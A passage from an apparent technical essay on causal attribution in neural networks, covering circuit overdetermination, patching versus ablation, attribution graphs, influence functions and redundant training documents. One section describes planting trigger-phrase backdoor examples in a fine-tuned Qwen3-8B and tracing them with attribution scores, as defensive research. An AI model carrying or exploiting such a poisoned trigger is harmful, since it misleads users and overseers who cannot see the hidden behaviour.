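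Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each remains detectable. The large effects of ADDER gates support this. But the OR connections on the name task behaved as overdetermination predicts, because removing one barely changed the output. These connections also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one later head, whereas AND gates combined heads with different functions. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites work on Llama 2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time.

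Noising and denoising together can still miss a cause. Suppose three heads each add 1 to a sum, and the model gives a certain answer whenever the sum is at least 2. With all three active, the sum is 3. Noising one head lowers the sum to 2, and denoising one head while the other two are inactive raises it only to 1. Neither test changes the answer, although the three heads together produced it.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for three connections in GPT-2. Removing any one of them left accuracy on the name task at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to between 31% and 32%, and removing all three reduced it to 31.2%. Testing the connections one at a time would therefore show almost no effect, whether the experimenter started with all three in place or all three removed. The result is odd because the connections form a single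 chain from the input through the first perceptron and head 10.7 to the output, so removing two should do little more than removing one. I would want a replication before relying on it much.

### Sufficient when patched, unnecessary when removed

Patching and ablation can also disagree about the same component. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that every component in a group can be sufficient to flip a decision when patched, while removing any single one fails to flip it. The proof treats the decision as the sign of a sum of contributions, and its smallest case has two heads:

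| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −½ | −½ | −1 | B |
| Contrasting prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Original, head 1 patched | 1 | −½ | ½ | A |
| Original, head 1 ablated | 0 | −½ | −½ | B |

Patching a head changes the total by the difference between the head's values on the two prompts, while ablating it changes the total by the head's value on the original prompt alone. Either effect can therefore be large when the other is small.

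Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but it also occurs with only one head. If head 2 is replaced with a constant of −½, the total is still −1 on the original prompt and is now ½ on the contrasting one. Patching the remaining head flips the answer, but ablating it does not. The disagreement comes from the replacement value, which is 1 for the patch and 0 for the ablation. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat patching and ablation scores as measurements of the same quantity, but a disagreement between them isn't evidence of redundancy.

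### Reporting a set of alternatives

When several components could each have produced an output, it would be better to report them in two lists than as a single circuit. One list would give the smallest sets of components that are enough to produce the output, and the other would give the smallest sets whose removal prevents it.

| How the inputs combine | Enough for the output | Removal prevents the output |
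|---|---|---|
| AND | A1 with A2 | A1; A2 |
| OR | A1; A2 | A1 with A2 |
| Any two of three | any pair | any pair |

If the inputs are all active and don't affect one another, the last column lists the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, including joint causes. The same format would also work for training documents that duplicate one another.

Listing every cause is rarely feasible. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that under one of the Halpern–Pearl definitions, identifying actual causes is NP-complete even in networks made only of AND and OR gates. Researchers can still search for some alternative circuits. Xi Chen and colleagues find one circuit, then repeat the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the name task in GPT-2, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero,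 yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Twenty searches produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in all twenty.

Xi Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many alternative mechanisms, all active in normal operation, but their own results cast doubt on whether all of them are active. Removing the first circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, even though more than 90% of the second circuit's connections were still in place. If the two circuits worked like inputs to an OR gate, the second should have kept the answers correct. A circuit that is sufficient when the rest of the network is switched off may not be sufficient, or even helpful, when the rest is active.

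The chain through head 10.7, for example, chose the right name 86.7% of the time by itself, although in the intact model this head lowers the score of "Mary". This is probably because the isolated head receives no information about where to attend, so it attends evenly to every word and lowers each name's score once per mention. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. The intact model doesn't seem to choose the name this way.

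A list of alternatives should therefore state which sets the researcher tested inside the working network and which only in isolation. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on choosing between candidate circuits, supports testing the rest of the network too. In its toy network, several candidates scored perfectly when the experimenter patched the circuit itself, and one stood out only when the experimenter patched everything else. The list should also state what "smallest" means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four senses, and a circuit can be minimal in one but not another. For example, a circuit may fail whenever it loses any one component, yet still work after losing two components that cancel each other.

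### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller introduces the problem with chains through a story from Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

Let F be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks and L be 1 if the hiker lives. Then D = F, and L = D or not F. On Lewis's account, the boulder's fall is a cause of the hiker's survival, because any chain of dependence is enough for causation. On Halpern's 2015 definition it isn't a cause, because the hiker still lives if we set F to 0, whether or not we hold D at 1.

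Mueller cites two sets of conditions from Halpern's later work that guarantee dependence from A through B to C. One set requires two values of A that lead to different results:

- A = a₁ leads to B = b₁, which leads to C = c₁.
- A = a₂ leads to B = b₂, and the two together lead to C = c₂.
- c₁ and c₂ are different.

The hiker story fails the last condition, because the hiker lives with or without the boulder. All the conditions hold when one billiard ball strikes a second, which then sinks a third. The other set of conditions requires that A can set B to any of its possible values, and that every path from A to C goes through B. The boulder can make the hiker duck or not duck, but the story fails the second requirement because the boulder also threatens the hiker by a path that doesn't go through the ducking.

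Mueller expects neurons, heads and learned features to meet these conditions only rarely. Many components influence B at once, so A alone seldom determines B's value, and the number of paths around B grows quickly with the number of layers.

### Where a succession feature comes from

Mueller's example is Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had published a circuit of learned features for this behaviour. It combined two mechanisms, one that copies from earlier lists and one that promotes the next number in a sequence. The second mechanism started at a feature in layer 3 that had no connections leading into it. The search had kept features according to their effect on the final answer, so the circuit couldn't show how the model computed the layer 3 feature.

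Mueller then used the same method to measure effects on the layer 3 feature instead of the answer. In one chain it found, features for particular numbers feed features for sequences of numbers in any order, which feed features for increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features that respond to every comma and leads to features that respond only to commas in lists of numbers. The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sampled texts more than succession in general.

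The new graph is good evidence about what activates the succession feature, although Mueller labelled the features by hand. It doesn't establish that the number detectors caused the answer "4". Inferring that from the two graphs together would repeat the mistake about the boulder, especially since the copying mechanism also supports the answer. Mueller advises including such earlier links but reading each one as a claim about its two ends only.

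### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs go further by combining effects along whole chains. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed their version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute, made of learned features, for the model's perceptrons and added a correction so that it matches the model exactly on one prompt. They also froze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt. This makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each edge in the graph represents one contribution. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for models that also process images.

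In a purely linear network, dependence carries along a chain unless another path cancels it. The usual influence score can't detect such cancellation. To compute it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node to sum to 1. They then multiply the edges along each path and add the results for all paths. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the matrix of influence scores is

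B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In an additive version of the hiker story, the boulder directly lowers survival by 1 and raises ducking by 1, which raises survival by 1, so its net effect is zero. After rescaling, the two edges into survival are 0.5 each and the edge from boulder to ducking is 1. The boulder's influence on survival is therefore 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, the highest possible score. A careful reader could notice the cancellation from the signs of the original edges, but the score that determines which nodes stay in the graph does not reflect it.

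Interventions can test whether dependence passes along a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention frozen, their experiments are almost bound to confirm the direct edges. The informative experiments test what they call "knock-on effects". For example, if A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A should also weaken C and the answer. Over 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the changes in later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly strong, but they compared only the sizes of the effects, not their directions. They also perturbed the substitute and the original model in the same way. The resulting changes were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged increasingly over further layers, so long chains are the least secure part of a graph.

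They tested some individual chains more directly. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows features for the final digits 6 and 9 feeding a feature for that pair, which feeds features for sums ending in 5 and then for 95. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 suppressed this chain, left the features for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The answer did depend on the start of this chain, but reversing a feature is a larger change than removing it, and Ameisen and colleagues report that they often need such large changes to affect the output. The experiment supports the claim that the answer was 95 because the features had their actual values rather than the opposite ones. This is weaker than a but-for result, which would show that the answer changes when the features are absent.

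Later studies report similar results. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared the strongest edges in graphs of 300 conversations with the results of 36,000 interventions. Agreement was substantial but fell as conversations grew from two turns to six, probably because the linear estimate omits more of the interactions in longer texts. *DifFRACT* (2026) tested indirect influence in an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. When pairs of features had similar predicted influence, in the low or middle range, the actual effects of ablation could still differ tenfold or more. A single edge can also represent many paths. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which traces differences between two versions of a model, edges include indirect effects that pass through the original model's perceptrons.

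Freezing attention also removes some causes from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to choose among three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at the correct option, but it omitted the part that most needs explaining, which is what made the model attend to that option.

### Chains through a bottleneck

Mueller responds to the problem of chains by arguing that dependence carries from the first link to the last when all influence must pass through the middle one. The whole residual stream after a given layer is such a bottleneck, because earlier layers can affect later ones only through it. But an entire layer's state is too coarse to explain much, and Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons, heads or features, which are easier to interpret.

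A bottleneck also guarantees less than Mueller suggests, because the conditions require A to be able to give B every value. Suppose that A is 1, B = A + 5, and the model answers "yes" whenever B is above 3. The answer depends on B, which depends on A, and the only path from A to the answer goes through B. Yet changing A to 0 only lowers B from 6 to 5, so the answer is still "yes". Changing A makes the difference between B being 6 and 5, but the answer depends on whether B is 6 rather than 3 or less.

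An experimenter can check a particular chain with two interventions on the same prompt. The experimenter first changes A and records whether the answer changes, then repeats the intervention while holding B at its original value. If the original answer returns, A's effect on the answer required a change in B. In the addition example, the experimenter would reverse the features for the final 6 while holding the feature for the pair 6 and 9 at its normal value. If Haiku answered 95 again, the effect would have run through the pair feature. If it still answered 98, the digit must also have reached the answer by a route that bypasses that feature.

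## What would training have been otherwise?

Patching and ablation change a finished model and rerun a prompt, which takes seconds. To find out whether a training example caused an answer, a researcher has to change the dataset and rerun training, which can take months for a large model. Leave-one-out retraining does this directly by removing one example and retraining, and the example passes the but-for test if the answer changes. But scoring all n examples this way takes n + 1 training runs, so researchers want an estimate that needs only one run.

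### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied an older statistical technique to this problem. Suppose training finds the weights θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over n examples. Let L(θ) be the loss on the example in question, which has weight 1/n in the average.

1. Give the example a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(θ). Setting ε to −1/n removes the example.
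2. At the minimum, the slope is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(θ) = 0. When ε changes, the weights must move to keep the slope at zero.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H × dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Because of the inverse, the weights move furthest in flat directions, where the other examples resist least.
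4. If m(θ) is the behaviour, the chain rule gives dm/dε = −∇m(θ*)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(θ*). Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removal:

change in m ≈ (1/n) × ∇m(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*)

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and is trained on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss ½(θ − value)². The best weight is their mean, 4, and H is 1. The slope of the loss on the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε is 6. Removing the 10 means setting ε to −1/4, so the estimated weight falls by 6/4, from 4 to 2.5. Retraining actually gives 2, the mean of the other three values. The estimate understates the change because it extrapolates linearly over the removal of a quarter of the dataset. With thousands of examples, the error would be tiny. But here, if the model answers "high" whenever its weight is above 2.2, the estimate wrongly implies that it would still answer "high" without the 10.

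The derivation assumes that the average loss is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point, and that training reaches that point, so neither the starting weights nor the order of the data affects the final weights. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a logistic regression model that meets these conditions, trained to classify handwritten digits. The estimate closely matched the results of retraining.

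### A different question in neural networks

Large language models don't meet these conditions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that the Hessian may have no inverse and that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence functions and retraining into five parts. Two are approximation errors, one from the linear approximation and one from estimating the inverse Hessian. The other three arise because the two procedures measure different things. Retraining starts from random weights, while the influence function describes movement away from the finished ones. The damping term that researchers add to make the Hessian invertible also holds the new weights close to the old. And if the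 original training stopped early, much of the change from retraining may come from training for longer, not from the missing example. In most of the networks tested, the two approximation errors were at most a tenth the size of the other three parts.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate what would happen if the finished model were adjusted to reduce an example's weight while keeping its other predictions roughly the same. Few people who use influence functions mean to estimate this, though it is useful for finding mislabelled data. It is the wrong counterfactual for actual causation because it concerns a model that partly unlearns an example rather than one that was never trained on it. Researchers who have only the finished model can hardly do better. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a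 benchmark for that situation in which the finished model is trained further, with and without the example. This measures how sensitive the model is to the example now, not what the example contributed.

### Three choices behind every score

Li and colleagues tested how much an influence score depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the example and the counterfactual training process. To get almost exact answers, they trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 small images of clothing from FashionMNIST. They ranked 1,000 training examples by their influence on each of 1,000 test images, varying one choice at a time. As a check, they repeated the comparisons with a small neural network on photographs from CIFAR-10. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

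| Choice varied | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | loss on the test picture; right class's lead over its closest rival | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Behaviour | loss on the test picture; right class's score alone | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Change to example | removal; extra weight of 0.001 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Change to example | removal; extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Training process | one gradient step; five steps | 0.96 | 0.97 |
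| Training process | one gradient step; inverse Hessian | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The last row has the widest consequences. Gradient similarity, a popular method that takes little compute, estimates the effect of one gradient step. Including the inverse Hessian gives the influence function instead. The two methods' rankings of training examples are almost unrelated even in a model that meets all the assumptions, so better approximations wouldn't make them agree.

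Removal and reweighting ranked examples in nearly the same order on FashionMNIST when the extra weight was tiny (τ = 0.98 at 0.00001), but they still disagreed about whether the example helped or hurt in 22% of cases. An extra weight of 0.1 is a very large change, equivalent to adding about 2,000 copies of the example if the loss is an average over 20,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two methods disagreed about whether the example helped or hurt for 89% to 95% of examples. A likely reason is the one Bae and colleagues identified, that the parameters of a network that hasn't finished training keep changing when training resumes, whichever example the researcher changes.

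The change made to an example sets the default, much as a replacement value does for an activation. In the four-number model, where the original weight is 4, different changes to the 10 give different results:

| Change to the 10 | Question | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | What if the developer had left it out? | 2 |
| Replace it with another example, a 6 | What if the developer had used something else instead? | 3 |
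| Relabel it as 1 | What if the annotator had recorded the right value? | 1.75 |
| Halve its weight | What if it had counted for less? | 3.14 |

If the model answers "high" above 2.2, training on the 10 rather than on no example or a correctly labelled one caused that answer, but training on the 10 rather than the 6 did not. Relabelling is the right comparison in a dispute over an annotator's mistake, and replacement is the right one for a data supplier whose contract would otherwise have gone to a rival. Reweighting mainly measures sensitivity, and it describes a dataset without the example only when the weight is zero. Koh and Liang's formula also covers replacement and relabelling, by subtracting the influence of the old version of the example from that of the new one.

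### Planted examples in a language model

Exact influence was infeasible to compute for language models, so Li and colleagues planted bad examples in the training data and tested which scores could be used to find them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 school science questions with written explanations. Of these, 500 had a wrong answer and another 500 had an explanation from a different question. They measured detection by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.10 for a random one.

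Scores based on the model's answer identified the wrong answers with a precision of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for scores based on its loss on the explanation. The order reversed for mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity reached 0.60 using the explanation and 0.24 using the answer's margin over the next most likely answer. An investigator who measures the wrong part of the reply could therefore rule out the training examples that caused the error.

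In a second experiment, 500 poisoned examples taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in one context but not in another. The attack worked on 80.9% of suitable prompts. TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints saved during training, scored highest. It reached 0.87 when the behaviour was measured by the model's score for the target answer, 0.48 when it was measured by the loss on the whole response and 0.10 when it was measured by the loss on the explanation. Li and colleagues then removed the 500 examples that the best version ranked highest and retrained the model. The attack's success rate fell to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed the actual poisoned examples.

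This is a real but-for test, but of a group of examples. About 84% of the removed examples were poisoned, so some 80 poisoned examples stayed in the data without sustaining the attack, and removing any single one would presumably have changed very little. The ranking of methods is less certain, because on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned a weaker version of the attack, just comparing the model's internal representations did better than TracIn (0.63 against 0.46).

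### Skipping a whole training stage

Investigators often want to know which stage of training produced a behaviour. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Shichang Zhang and colleagues define a stage's accountability score as the model's actual performance minus the performance it would have had if training had skipped only that stage's updates. They measure performance as the log-probability the model gives to the right answer.

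To avoid retraining, the method starts from a record of how far each step in the stage moved the weights and carries that shift forward through the later steps. The full method includes momentum and weight decay. Without them, each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss on that step's data. With η = 0.1 and H = 2, 80% of the shift remains after one step and 11% after ten. If the later data doesn't constrain a weight, H is zero and the shift is unchanged. A step's effect is the remaining shift multiplied by the slope of the performance measure, and the stage's score is the sum of its steps' effects.

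The possible error can grow exponentially with the number of steps that follow, so the score is most reliable for late stages, and pretraining is the hardest stage to score. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the results of retraining without the stage. On handwritten digits the average correlation across test examples was 0.95. Three-stage runs on other data gave mixed results:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
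|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of celebrities | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments (fine-tuned Gemma-3) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

They also divided a run on the celebrity photographs into ten stages and looked for those that made the model more likely to use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages reduced the model's log-probability for the gender label by 0.11, and skipping the lowest-scoring one raised it by 0.09. The score was worse at detecting poisoned data when an attacker spread it evenly over every batch. The correlations show that the score ranks test examples well, but not that it predicts when an answer would change. Zhang and colleagues regard the score's use on large models as an open question.

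### When later stages respond to earlier ones

The phrase "had this stage not occurred" leaves open what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues let the learning-rate schedule run on as before when they skipped a few mislabelled batches, but restarted the schedule and the optimiser at the next stage when they skipped a whole one. Both times they kept the later data the same, although developers often choose a stage based on the results of an earlier one.

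Suppose stage 2 raises a model's rudeness score from 0 to 3. The developers notice and add stage 3, which lowers the score by 3, back to 0. Replaying stage 3 without stage 2 gives a score of −3, which makes stage 2's effect +3. But nobody would have added stage 3 to a polite model. If we remove both stages, the score is still 0, so stage 2 had no effect. Stage 2 is like the boulder in the hiker example, because it both created the problem and prompted the response that removed it.

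Both counterfactuals are well defined here, but they are different. Holding the later stages fixed is a contingency test, like freezing the other attention heads while changing one, and a computer can replay it alone. Letting the later stages change in response is the but-for test. Replaying it also requires evidence about what people would have done, such as a written training plan or the evaluation that led to stage 3.

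For some training stages, it is doubtful whether we can remove an earlier stage and keep the later one the same. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on outputs it has just produced, and without the earlier stage it would have produced different ones. Replaying the recorded outputs would train it on another model's text, while generating new ones would change the later stage.

### Which document taught the fact

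Later training can also hide an early document's contribution. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) measure the effect of removing an example from the particular step at which the model saw it. They point out that an early document about quantum computing, for instance, has less influence on the finished model if the model later sees several similar documents, because it could learn the same material from those.

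The early document may still have taught the model the fact. Suppose a weight starts at 0, each of two documents about the fact closes 90% of the remaining distance to 1, and the model states the fact whenever the weight is above 0.5. The first document moves the weight from 0 to 0.9, and the second moves it from 0.9 to 0.99. Removing either one would leave the weight at 0.9, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0.09. Neither passes the but-for test, because the model would still state the fact. But the first document moved the weight past the threshold, and the second added little.

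This is the rock-throwing story, with the first document as Suzy and the second as Billy. We can add a variable for whether the second document took the weight past 0.5, which it did not. With that variable held at its actual value, the first document is a cause under Halpern's 2015 definition, and the second is not. Leave-one-out scores and influence functions cannot distinguish the two documents, but a log of the weights after each step can. Wang and colleagues point out that influence functions give identical examples identical scores wherever they occur in training, because the formula uses only the final weights.

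Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, report what may be a real instance. They trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two pictures of a "1". One picture had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. They present this as a sign that the scores are unreliable, but some of the change could be correct if the network learned mostly from whichever picture came first. Hoogland (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, also found that one example's influence on another can peak or change sign as a model moves from one phase of learning to the next.

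### The model trained and the average model

Because training involves chance, Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could remove and a part that no method can attribute to the data. They eliminate the second part by fixing the starting parameters and the data order. Their method, MAGIC, then computes the exact slope of the behaviour with respect to each example's weight, through the whole training run. They tested it by removing a random 1% of the data and retraining. The predicted and actual losses correlated at 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model on which earlier methods did no better than guessing.

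This success has two limits. First, the method needs a smooth training procedure, in which small changes to the examples' weights have steady effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, so developers may have to modify training before it starts. Second, the method estimates the effect of removing several examples by adding their slopes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the benefit of this approach, that a single calculation predicts the result of removing any subset of the data. But for the two documents above, the slopes predict that removing both would lower the weight by 0.18, when it would actually fall by 0.99.

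Most other methods estimate an average over possible training runs, which can differ from what happened in any one run. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Their average effects are equal, but in the single model a company deploys, the second example either lowered accuracy by a full point or had no effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a related case in a small regression task, where removing one example changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

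Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that researchers commonly confuse the average effect of data across training runs with its effect in a single run. The average is the right quantity for deciding what to leave out of the next dataset. A claim that certain data caused a deployed model's behaviour concerns a single run. In that run, the random seed may also pass the but-for test, if another seed would have produced a model without the behaviour.

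### Choosing a method to suit a claim

With so many choices available, methods disagree widely in practice. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models of up to 8 billion weights on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the pattern was much the same across models. Schoenegger and Roth did not compare any method with retraining, so their results don't show which method is right.

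Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Gradient similarity and a version of the influence function predicted each other well, even though the average correlation between their full rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth infer that the two methods preserve much of the same information about which document matters more. But their test fits the direction of the prediction separately for each prompt, so a method that reverses the order of every pair also scores perfectly. High accuracy with almost no average correlation more likely means that the two methods rank documents similarly for some prompts and in the opposite order for others.

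Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even if other methods give negative results. They suggest their own evidence reduces this risk by showing that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture. A stronger safeguard would be to specify the behaviour, the change and the training process before computing any scores, then remove the top-ranked examples and retrain. In Li and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a data supplier who wanted to clear the poisoned examples of blame could have reported gradient similarity, which ranked few of them highly. Retraining without its top-ranked examples would have exposed the mistake, because the attack still worked nearly as well after they were removed.

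## When many documents teach the same fact

Li and colleagues' 500 poisoned examples all taught the same habit. Ordinary training data is similarly redundant, because many documents state the same facts in different words. This redundancy makes it harder for attribution methods to find the documents that taught a fact. It also raises a conceptual problem, because even an exact measurement may show that no single document made a difference.

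### Invented facts, in one document or fifty

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which tests how attribution methods perform when several documents teach the same fact. The researchers invented the facts, so a model could learn them only from the documents they supplied. In the main task, each fact concerns a function that returns the same value for every input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents of about 140 words on each function, in genres such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 50 of these facts, with 1 to 50 documents for each. They tested it with prompts such as "The output of f2(67) is", a wording they kept out of the documents.

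Each attribution method ranked all the training documents by their influence on the answer. If N documents state a fact, a method's recall is the share of them that appear in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02. EK-FAC is an influence function that approximates the Hessian to save compute. TRAK makes a similar correction but first randomly compresses each document's gradient, normally to 4,000 numbers. BM25 is a keyword search that doesn't use the model.

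| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both gradient-based methods got worse with repetition, although much of TRAK's decline came from the heavy compression. In another version of the task, Yu and colleagues added one-line distractors that copied the wording of the test prompt and gave the same answer for a different function. Standard TRAK's recall then fell to 0.01 or less at every level of repetition, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06.

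The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of having more documents per fact. To keep the length of training constant, it used each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only 4 times when there were 50. Some of the decline could come from this difference.

### Why the scores missed the documents

When Yu and colleagues scored individual tokens, they found that only a few in each document carried evidence about the fact, mainly the answer itself. Standard methods average over the whole document, which dilutes this evidence. The usual training loss makes the problem worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability p,

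gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p / (1 − p)). Once the model has learned a function's value, it predicts that value with near certainty. At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth, so the token that states the fact may count for less than words the model finds hard to predict.

The proposed fix is to use the negative log-odds as the loss and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, simple gradient similarity had a recall of 0.01. Averaging the top ten tokens alone raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and both changes raised it to 1.00. In the version without distractors, EK-FAC with both changes found every document at every level of repetition.

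The fix didn't improve standard TRAK's recall with 50 documents, which stayed at 0.07. Standard TRAK has no separate scores for tokens, so it could use only the new loss. In a harder task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues, the fix raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55.

Dilution better explains why recall was low than why it fell with repetition. The documents were about the same length however many taught each fact, and gradient similarity already scored 0.01 with one document per fact. Still, EK-FAC's recovery shows that the gradients contained the evidence despite the repetition, so EK-FAC's low recall in the main task was a failure of estimation.

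### Which documents should a method find?

In the benchmark, every document that states the fact counts as a right answer. But when 50 documents state it, probably none of them is a but-for cause of the model's answer. Models trained on five documents per fact answered every test prompt correctly, so 49 documents would almost certainly have been enough. An exact leave-one-out measurement would show that removing any one document left the answer unchanged, so the benchmark would mark the measurement as a failure.

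The benchmark's standard fits the NESS test better, under which a document is a cause if it is a necessary part of some sufficient set. Models trained on one document per fact answered about 89% of prompts correctly, so a single document can be sufficient. But those models were trained on each document 200 times, and four times might not be enough. Yu and colleagues labelled the documents by their content, without testing which sets were sufficient. BM25 would score just as well on a model that had learned nothing. High recall is evidence about causes here only because the invented facts have no other source.

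With real facts, the documents that state a fact can be quite different from those that most affect a model's accuracy on it. Yu and colleagues also trained a small model on 1.56 million examples drawn from encyclopedia sentences and chose 50 facts it had learned. According to existing labels, 11,522 examples stated these facts. Removing all of them and retraining lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by only 9 percentage points. Removing the same number of examples chosen by EK-FAC, with both fixes, lowered it by 46 points, although this set contained on average only 28% of the examples that stated each fact. It also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kinds by 14 points, so some of the removed examples probably taught a general pattern, such as how to complete a sentence about a birthplace.

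Better estimates can help a method find influential examples. They can't give a redundant document a leave-one-out effect, because the true effect is zero.

### Zero, a share and a distance

*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) gives an exact version of this result. In its simplified setting, training examples fall into groups. Any one example teaches the model as much as its whole group does, and a model trained on none of the group incurs a penalty ρ. If every group has at least two members, every example's leave-one-out value is zero, although removing a whole group would incur the penalty. The Shapley value of each example in a group of m is ρ/m.

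The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the people who produced it. Let v(S) be the model's performance after training on the set S. To find the value of example i, list all the training examples in some order and let S be those before i. Then average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

If any one of m documents is enough to teach the fact, only the first in the order improves the model. Each document comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each gets 1/m of the credit. The values of all the examples add up to the difference in performance between training on everything and training on nothing.

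Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a different measure. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Something that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1. The measure builds on Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition of actual causation, which allows such hypothetical changes to the other votes.

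Suppose that 50 interchangeable documents state a fact, and that a model gives the right answer if it trains on at least 25 of them. For any one document:

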